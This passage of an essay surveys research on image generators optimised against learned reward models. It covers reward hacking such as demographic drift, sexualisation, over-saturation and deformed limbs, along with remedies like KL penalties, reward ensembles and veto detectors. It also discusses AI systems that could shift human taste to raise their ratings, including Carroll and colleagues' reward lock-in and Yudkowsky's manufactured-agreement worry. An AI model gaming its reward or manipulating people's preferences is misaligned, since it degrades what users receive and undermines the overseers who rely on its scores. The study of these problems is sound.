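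To study race, they searched for noise that would produce, for example, an Asian woman from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor in a hospital, then optimised that noise under the same prompt. After optimisation for HPS, an average of 89.2% of the pictures that had not shown a White person now showed one. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Pictures of White people overwhelmingly stayed White. Optimising for ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men.

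The prompts used to test for sexualisation described full-body photographs of people in everyday situations, such as eating pizza or riding a bike. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The increase in bare skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men.

These results rely on automatic classifiers. The one for race used CLIP to compare each picture with photographs of people who had reported their own race, so a change of lighting or style could register as a change of race. The starting pictures were also unusual, because the researchers had to search for noise that would produce them, so any disturbance might have pushed them back towards what the generator normally makes. But when the researchers lowered the scores instead of raising them, Black, Latino and Asian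 people mostly kept their apparent race, so the direction of the optimisation mattered.

Unlike the gilt-frame example, the change in race can happen without any single picture being wrong. A picture of a White doctor matches the prompt, and a rater who saw only that picture would have no reason to mark it down. The loss appears only across many pictures, so a reward model that scores them one at a time can't detect it.

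### Measurements of over-optimisation

By 2023, researchers who used reward models to train image generators had noticed that the images could become less varied and develop patterns specific to the reward. Researchers have since tracked this decline more closely.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that when a generator was trained on HPSv2, the score kept rising, but picture quality began to collapse after about 160 training steps, and colours became severely over-saturated. The paper attributes this partly to GRPO, a common training method. The generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score and divides by the standard deviation. If four pictures score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303, the results are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would give the same results. Differences too small to mean anything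 can therefore affect training as strongly as real ones. Using comparisons between pairs of pictures as the reward avoided the collapse.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a small image generator called Janus-Pro on several rewards. Training on HPS raised the HPS and LAION scores, but the pictures matched their prompts less well, and the measurements began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. With every reward they tried, some pictures had duplicated limbs or merged objects, such as a human body with a bear's head.

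To find out why the rewards didn't prevent this, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one had such faults. HPS scored the picture without faults higher in 53% of pairs, the LAION predictor in 42% and ImageReward in about 68%. If a reward model can't detect a deformed racket, the generator can learn to draw one when doing so raises the score for something else.

The kind of fault depends on the reward. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a generator that added unrequested people and drifted towards animation late in training. Ban and colleagues observed the opposite drift, towards photorealism, even with prompts for cartoons. They also found that more recent generators still have problems. When they trained FLUX.2-dev on either PickScore or their own reward model, the score kept rising while picture quality levelled off and then fell.

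Much of this evidence consists of example pictures and other automatic scores, which may also miss some faults. Human judgments are more direct, but they usually cover one finished generator rather than all of training. In *GDRO* (2026), the reward came from a program that read the text in a picture, and one generator learned to make the text so large that it crowded out detail. Its reward was higher, but people who compared its text with that of two other methods mostly called the accuracy a tie. Maerten and colleagues optimised prompts instead of training a generator. People preferred pictures optimised for their own predicted taste to those optimised for other people's taste or with existing methods.

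Some human tests favour the optimised pictures. In a blind comparison reported in *Z-Reward* (2026), professional annotators preferred the optimised generator to its starting point by a net 41.3%, which would be a win rate of about 71% if there were no ties. The quality of the reward model also matters. Ma and colleagues trained two copies of a generator in the same way, one on HPSv3 and one on HPSv3++. Twelve people compared the results for 100 prompts and preferred the pictures from the HPSv3++ copy 77.5% of the time.

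Optimising a learned taste often improves pictures, at least for a while. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that developers can stop training before the collapse, but this leaves its causes in place. Developers also have to recognise when to stop, which they can't do from the score they are watching.

### Limits on drift

The most common remedy penalises a generator for moving away from its original version. The developers keep a copy of the original and compare how likely the two versions are to make each new picture. They then train the generator to maximise

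average score − *β* × KL(new ‖ original)

KL, the measure of mismatch in Brielmann and Dayan's formula, is zero when the old and new versions of the system are equally likely to make any given picture. A larger *β* keeps the new version closer to the old one. In the ideal solution, the new probability of a picture is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(score/*β*).

Suppose the bonus in the gilt-frame example is always ten. The table shows how common the frames become and how much the optimisation increases people's liking, leaving aside any effect of the frames.

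| *β* | Pictures with a gilt frame | Gain in liking |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 96% | 0.59 |

A limit strict enough to keep the frames rare also gives up most of the improvement, while a loose one puts a frame in almost every picture. No value of *β* gives the improvement without the frames, because the penalty measures only how unlikely the original generator was to produce a picture, not whether people like it.

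In practice, a limit can reduce the gain only slightly. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that a generator trained on PickScore raised its score from 22.34 to 23.41 without a limit and to 23.31 with one, a gain about a tenth smaller. On ImageReward, which was not used in training, the version with a limit did slightly better (1.28 against 1.24). Some of the extra PickScore gained without the limit may therefore not have made the images better for anyone.

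*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) found that stricter limits slowed training and led to worse results. But *VARD* (2025) found that without any limit, pictures lost fidelity as the reward rose. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025), methods that follow the reward model's gradient directly reached high LAION scores, but their pictures became much less varied and matched their prompts less well.

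*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* calls such limits essential but says only that they delay the faults. The limits also preserve the original generator's tendencies. If it hardly ever made cubist pictures, a strict limit will keep cubism rare even for people who love it. Critics of Grace's comparison had this drawback in mind.

### Several reward models at once

Developers can also combine several reward models, hoping that if one overrates a picture, the others won't. If four models each correlate with liking at 0.588 and their errors are independent, their average correlates at 0.82. The picture with the highest average score out of 1,000 would then be 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in liking, instead of 1.91 with a single model. Averaging doesn't help if all four models make the same errors.

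Real reward models share errors. Hong and colleagues combined HPS with a program that checks whether the requested objects are present. Training became more stable, but the pictures still had over-saturated colours and deformed objects, since neither reward reliably penalised them. The researchers then used about 200 labelled pictures to write instructions for a vision-language model that detects such faults. This detector scored the picture without these faults higher in 80% of the test pairs. Adding it to HPS raised realism on a benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. The pictures may have become less beautiful, or garish colours may have inflated the earlier score.

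A detector added as a reward can become a new target for the generator to exploit. Ban and colleagues therefore use detectors only as vetoes. Their method scores each picture in several steps:

1. A preference model, trained on human votes, gives a score for overall appeal.
2. An AI judge answers a checklist of questions about whether the picture contains what the prompt asked for.
3. If the prompt is strict, the judge also checks for unwanted additions. For a request like "a country road in an Impressionist style", it skips this step, because adding flowers is a fair creative choice.
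4. The method puts these scores on a common scale, so that none dominates just because its numbers are larger.
5. Detectors look for known faults, such as garbled text or unwanted photorealism. If they find one, any positive preference score becomes zero.

If the user wanted a cartoon, a photorealistic picture that scores 2 for appeal would drop to 0. A picture that scores −1 would stay at −1. A picture without faults gets no bonus, so the detectors can't add to the generator's reward.

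Visitors to Arena's website then compared the results. FLUX.2-dev gained 69 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with its original version. Another generator, Ideogram-4, gained about 20 points, which corresponds to winning about 53%.

The method takes a lot of computation, because an AI judge has to answer many questions about every picture. The vetoes also cover only faults that someone has already noticed. Ban and colleagues built their preference model from the same network that serves as the judge, Qwen3.6-27B. That network could recognise several kinds of fault when asked, but optimising the preference model alone still made pictures worse. The ability to recognise faults prevented this only once the developers made it part of the reward, which is a small example of the gap between knowing what is good and pursuing it.

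### Fresh human judgments

Both of these remedies rely on judgements people have already given. A more direct approach is to show people the generator's new pictures, collect their choices, retrain the reward model and repeat. Optimisation then helps to find the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates gilt frames, the generator will produce many of them, and people can mark them down. In Byrnes's theory, a sour apple corrects the brain's prediction of sweetness in a similar way.

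Old judgments also become less useful as generators improve. Maerten and colleagues warn that reward models trained on older pictures may steer new generators back towards older faults. Ban and colleagues trained a reward model on votes collected over almost 14 months on pictures from more than 100 generators, but they still saw over-optimisation when they used it alone. Even a large and recent collection therefore does not replace judgments of the pictures that the optimisation produces.

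The main limit is people's time. A generator can make thousands of pictures while a person judges one, so people can judge only a sample in each round and may miss a rare fault. They may also share the reward model's bias. If raters favour attractive faces, more of their votes will strengthen that preference. Raters would have to judge whole sets of pictures to notice the changes in race that Abdel Magid and colleagues measured.

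A powerful AI could also interfere with the judgments. In 2004 Hibbard amended his plan so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the AI's idea of happiness, much as new labels correct a reward model. Read the Sequences gives Yudkowsky's reply, that such an AI could mass-produce something that its model classified as agreement. Image generators can't do this, because they can influence the raters only through the pictures.

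### What this means for the argument about faces

The experiments support the critics' distinction between predicting and optimising. Reward models that predict people's choices fairly well still give rising scores to pictures that are getting worse. This happened in ordinary training, without a specially designed attack.

They also support part of Grace's case. The generators had learned what pictures look like before anyone optimised them, and keeping them close to what they had learned prevented much of the damage. People often preferred the optimised pictures when the reward models were better and some correction was applied. The errors were not severe enough for a little optimisation to ruin everything, contrary to what a strong reading of Yudkowsky's fragility argument might suggest.

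The larger dispute concerns systems that can act in the world and are hard to correct. A rater can see at a glance that a sky is too orange or that a tennis racket is bent, and developers can restore an earlier version of the generator. People are much worse at judging whether a complicated plan will turn out well. An AI that produced permanent smiles, or that changed what people liked, could receive excellent ratings without any fault that raters could see.

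## What it would take to protect values that depend on human senses

If an image generator learns to exploit its reward model, developers can restore an earlier version of it, but nobody can restore the earlier tastes of people who have been looking at its pictures for years. If those people have come to like what the generator makes, their ratings will not reveal a problem, and whether there is one depends on what was worth protecting.

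### Beautiful things, enjoyment and the freedom to change

Suppose an AI learns the average taste of 2026 and then stops learning. Governments and companies put it in charge of museums, streets, parks and most new images. For the next two centuries, it keeps their average score, judged by 2026 taste, as high as it can.

By the standards of 2026, the AI would protect beautiful things very well. It would repair popular buildings, clean rivers and produce vast numbers of pictures of sunny harbours. It would do less to protect art that most people dislike. If its taste resembled that of the LAION predictor, it might let most of Picasso's work decay.

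Protecting the paintings would not ensure that people keep enjoying them. If Brielmann and Dayan are right that pleasure comes partly from learning, people may be bored with the harbour paintings by 2050. The AI would not detect this, because its scores describe the viewers of 2026. An AI that protected enjoyment instead could neglect the paintings and give everyone a drug that made them enjoy looking at blank walls.

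People could also keep the beautiful things and the enjoyment but lose the ability to judge and change their taste. Children who grow up among the harbours and see nothing else might like them all their lives. They would never discover Cubism or invent a style that nobody in 2026 would have liked.

Ratings can't establish which of these matters most, because that is a question about values. Some people would rather a beautiful planet existed than a dull one, even if nobody could ever see it. Others think beauty matters only because someone enjoys it.

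Many people also care who made a picture. *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* found that people who saw no labels preferred AI-generated works to similar paintings by humans. Earlier studies, most of which examined the effect of labels, had largely found a bias against AI art. Chen (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people guessed whether a human had made each of 50 pictures and were asked for their favourite. For every picture, people were more likely to think a human had made it if it was their favourite. Among the people most hostile to AI art, 47% still chose an AI-generated favourite. At every level of opinion about AI art, between a third and two-fifths of people chose an AI-generated favourite that they believed a human had made.

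The test can't show whether people credited a picture to a human because they liked it, or liked it because they thought a human had made it. But if some of them wanted a connection with a human artist, a system could earn their highest rating without giving them that connection.

### Whether an AI should share human taste

In *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, Helliwell (2024) argues that we should not want AI to be fully aligned with human aesthetic values. She supports the philosopher Martin Peterson's moderate view that an AI should share some human values but need not share all of them all the time. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*The Art of Misalignment*), she gives the example of Van Gogh, whose work people came to admire only later. An AI that always supplied what people thought they wanted would leave no room for such art.

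One of Helliwell's interviewers suggests that people may have valued beauty all along, and that innovative art only taught them to find it in more places. If so, a fully aligned AI could also look for new kinds of beauty. Helliwell replies that an AI learns people's values from what they say and do, so it could not find a value that nobody yet shows signs of having.

Helliwell's argument against relying on current ratings is strong, but its examples were chosen in hindsight. Audiences have also rejected much work that nobody later admired, so dislike alone is poor evidence that a picture is ahead of its time. An AI that challenges people's taste is useful only if they remain free to look, object and perhaps change their minds. The argument is therefore mainly a reason to protect people's ability to change their taste.

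Helliwell does not think aesthetic value should override everything else. Some restaurants serve meals in the dark so that diners notice more about the food. She imagines an AI that sees how rewarding people find this and permanently damages their eyesight to give them a similar experience all day. The idea might be creative, but it would plainly harm them and change the senses on which their later judgments depend.

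In *Made by and for humans?*, Arielli (2024) asks whether AI should only replicate human taste. He warns that a system built on average preferences will tend to produce kitsch, which pleases at first and then becomes dull. There is also no single correct set of ratings to learn from. The same sunset can be beautiful to one person and kitsch to another, partly because people use taste to set themselves apart from other social groups.

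Arielli also speculates about machines with aesthetic goals of their own. They might compose music too complex for people to follow, then simplify it for human listeners, much as a chess program can play below its full strength. If no person could enjoy the full version, its value would not depend on human senses, and making more of it would not benefit the people whose taste was at stake.

### Pluralism and the popular default

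Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, object to training every generator towards one general taste. In their tests, reward models often marked down unpolished pictures even when the user had asked for them. They argue that users then adapt to the model's taste, an effect they call *reversed alignment*. For example, someone who asks for a bleak picture and keeps getting a pleasant one may conclude that the request was wrong and stop making it. Guo and colleagues did not measure this effect.

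They also apply the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value capture*, in which people come to base their decisions on a simplified version of a rich value. For example, someone who took up walking for pleasure might end up caring mainly about their step count. The idea fits developers who train a generator to raise a score, but it fits most users less well because they never see the score. Arielli notes that some musicians write songs to suit streaming platforms, which is closer to Nguyen's examples.

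The opposing case is that a generator must choose a style when a short prompt doesn't specify one, and a popular style will suit most people. Blur and bad lighting are also often mistakes, so avoiding them usually helps. Guo and colleagues accept such a default as long as users can override it. They add that Nano Banana and GPT-Image make both conventional and unconventional pictures well, so developers don't have to sacrifice one for the other.

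That reply is convincing for users who know what they want and say so, but it does less to address the default, which determines whatever users leave unsaid. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) gave 27 generators simple prompts for people such as doctors and cooks, without mentioning their looks. Human raters judged faces from 23 of these generators and, on average, found every generator's faces more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale.

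### When AI output shapes the ratings

Human ratings can correct a model only if they reflect something other than the model's own influence. Suppose people's favourite level of colour saturation is 50 out of 100, and a generator trained on their ratings overshoots by 4, to 54. As people get used to its pictures, their favourite level moves halfway towards what they see, to 52. The developers then collect new ratings and retrain the generator, which overshoots by 4 again, to 56. After ten rounds, people's favourite level is 70.

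No test during this process would show an error of more than 4 points, because people's taste changes along with the generator. To detect the drift, developers would need records of what people liked earlier, or ratings from people who had not seen the generator's pictures.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured a similar loop with a simpler judgment. Fifty people saw groups of twelve faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time.

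New participants then did the same task and saw the network's answer after giving their own. Before they saw any of its answers, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. This rose to 56.3% during the trials with the network, and to 61.4% in the last block of trials. In a version where people saw other people's answers instead of the network's, their bias did not grow.

The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias towards "more sad", its own bias stayed at 3 points. When they used random labels with the same bias, it classified every group as more sad. If the labels contain no information about the faces, always giving the more common answer is the best way to match them.

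Judgments of taste are noisy too. Suppose 53% of people prefer a glossy picture and 47% a rough one. A Bradley–Terry model can represent this accurately with a score gap of just 0.12. But a generator that always maximizes the score will make only glossy pictures, and people may then get used to them. The questions in the experiment with faces had right answers, though, and people may be less willing to defer to a computer about what is beautiful.

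### Experiments on narrowing and changing taste

*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) reports an experiment with no people in the loop. One model made a picture from a prompt, another described the picture, and the description became the next prompt. The 700 runs started from varied prompts, but after 100 rounds the results fell into about twelve kinds of scene, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and palatial rooms. One run started with a prompt about a prime minister working on a peace deal and ended with a picture of a luxurious red room.

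The number of scenes depends on how they are grouped, but similar scenes recurred across settings and with other combinations of models. When people retell stories from memory in a chain, the stories also drift towards what the tellers expect, so this tendency is not unique to machines. The experiment shows what the models do when nobody chooses among their pictures, but most people who use them do choose.

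Human involvement may not be enough to keep AI-assisted designs from looking alike. Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, studied 73 websites that graduate students had built with the AI tool Lovable. Each student worked for a different real business, and the grading rewarded original design. In the main analysis, 64 of the sites (88%) fell into six visual groups, though other settings produced between three and twelve groups. The sites were clearly similar, but it is unclear how much Lovable contributed, because the study had no comparison group working without AI or with a different tool. Websites had also been growing more alike since about 2007, partly because designers shared software and had to make sites work on mobile phones.

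*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI (2026)* found that people writing with AI gradually moved away from its first suggestions and recovered much, but not all, of the lost diversity.

Recommendation systems can influence taste by choosing what people see. *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity (2025)* describes the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, in which listeners were far more likely to play songs that the site advertised on its landing page, largely regardless of quality.

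Better recommendations can spread attention more widely. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption (2026)* reports an experiment with more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days, some got a frozen version of the recommender and others got one that Netflix kept improving. The improvements shifted viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, with little effect on obscure ones. This is good evidence that better algorithms don't have to narrow what people watch. But both groups had recommendations, so the experiment can't show what people would have chosen without them.

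Alvero and colleagues provide more direct evidence that AI pictures can change later judgments. They asked 570 people to assess job applicants from written profiles with photographs. Depending on the group, some profiles had ordinary photographs, retouched versions of them, or AI-generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive. Everyone also assessed the same twelve real candidates. People who had seen the AI faces advanced 72.5% of these candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% among those who saw ordinary photographs and 78.2% among those who saw retouched ones.

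The drop of about five percentage points was only just statistically significant (p = 0.037). The AI faces also differed from the real ones in polish and demographics, so beauty may not have caused the whole effect. The experiment covered one job in one session, so it did not measure lasting changes in taste.

The evidence on longer-term changes is more about ideas than beauty. *The Lock-in Hypothesis (2025)* found that the range of concepts in people's messages to GPT models dropped after new versions came out, and stayed lower. This fits a feedback loop in which models learn people's views and then reinforce them, but the drop might also have happened because new versions attracted different users or tasks.

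### Four designs and their weaknesses

An AI meant to protect someone's taste needs a rule for what to do when that taste changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows how much this rule matters when the AI itself can cause the change.

Suppose Anna rates pictures from 0 to 10, and an AI chooses what she sees for a year. She would rate varied pictures 6 every day. She would rate glossy pictures 3 for the first 30 days, then 8 once she had seen nothing else for that long. The table shows her total ratings for the year, depending on which version of her taste the AI uses to judge all the pictures.

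| Taste used to judge the pictures | Varied pictures | Glossy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's at the start | 2,190 | 1,095 |
| Anna's on each day | 2,190 | 2,770 |
| Anna's at the end | 2,190 | 2,920 |

A *fixed model* keeps using the taste Anna had at the start, so it would show her varied pictures. This works only if the model is right from the outset, even about pictures that nobody has made yet. If it had learned her taste after her month of glossy pictures, it would keep showing her glossy pictures even if she later tired of them. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, and the AI that froze the taste of 2026 would do the same to everyone.

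Fixed models can also misjudge new kinds of images. Alvero and colleagues used models trained on ratings of real faces to compare three versions of the image generator Midjourney. In the models' scores, the generated faces' advantage in attractiveness over photographs shrank from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations, but in human ratings it grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale.

An *updated model* can correct such errors and follow real changes in taste. But it needs to distinguish changes Anna would welcome from changes the AI caused to raise its score, and her ratings alone don't contain that information. If the AI maximises her ratings as she gives them and plans more than 75 days ahead, it will choose the glossy pictures. Retraining it afterwards won't help, because by then she will sincerely prefer those pictures.

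Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise long-run engagement have this incentive. Planning less far ahead would remove it in Anna's case, but may lead a system to favour clickbait, which attracts people but later disappoints them. A generator trained on scores for single pictures does not plan over Anna's year, so the problem is more pressing for recommenders and personal assistants.

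An updated system can also make a temporary change in behaviour last without planning to. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions (2026)* describes a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. Its recommender learned from the behaviour the campaign had encouraged, and the change in engagement persisted after the campaign ended. Developers could look for such effects by keeping a comparison group, as Netflix did, though people who have seen little AI-generated art may be hard to find for such a group.

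Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter rule. The AI may act only if the person would judge the result at least as good as having no AI under every taste they could come to have. This allows influence that the person would accept under all those tastes, but often the only permitted action is to do nothing. They compared eight possible objectives and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

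*Individual models* would keep Anna's taste from being averaged with the crowd's, but they need enough information about each person. The personalised model PAMELA learned little about new people from 15 ratings each. Asking questions may help. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment (2026)* describes a system that interviews people about their taste and then predicts their ratings better than human predictors do. The system still has difficulty with preferences that people can't put into words, such as the museum visitor's love of one still life.

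More accurate models of individual taste could also lead to the aesthetic echo chambers Arielli warns of, where people see only what already suits them and no longer share a common culture. An individual model can also steer a person's taste or keep it from changing, just as a model of average taste can.

*Leaving the final judgment to people* requires less accuracy from the learner, but the learner has to offer real alternatives, including some that it expects people to dislike. People also often accept the first result that looks good enough. In nine recorded sessions from the website study, students made 440 spoken judgments of the AI's work and mentioned originality in only 3.4% of them. Among the students who answered a survey, those with more unusual sites were not detectably more satisfied.

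The students could hardly have known how unusual their sites were, because they didn't have everyone else's to compare them with. Boussioux and colleagues suggest that such tools should give people feedback on originality. That would help people make a better-informed choice, but another learned model would probably measure the originality, and people would need to check its results against their own sense of what looks alike.
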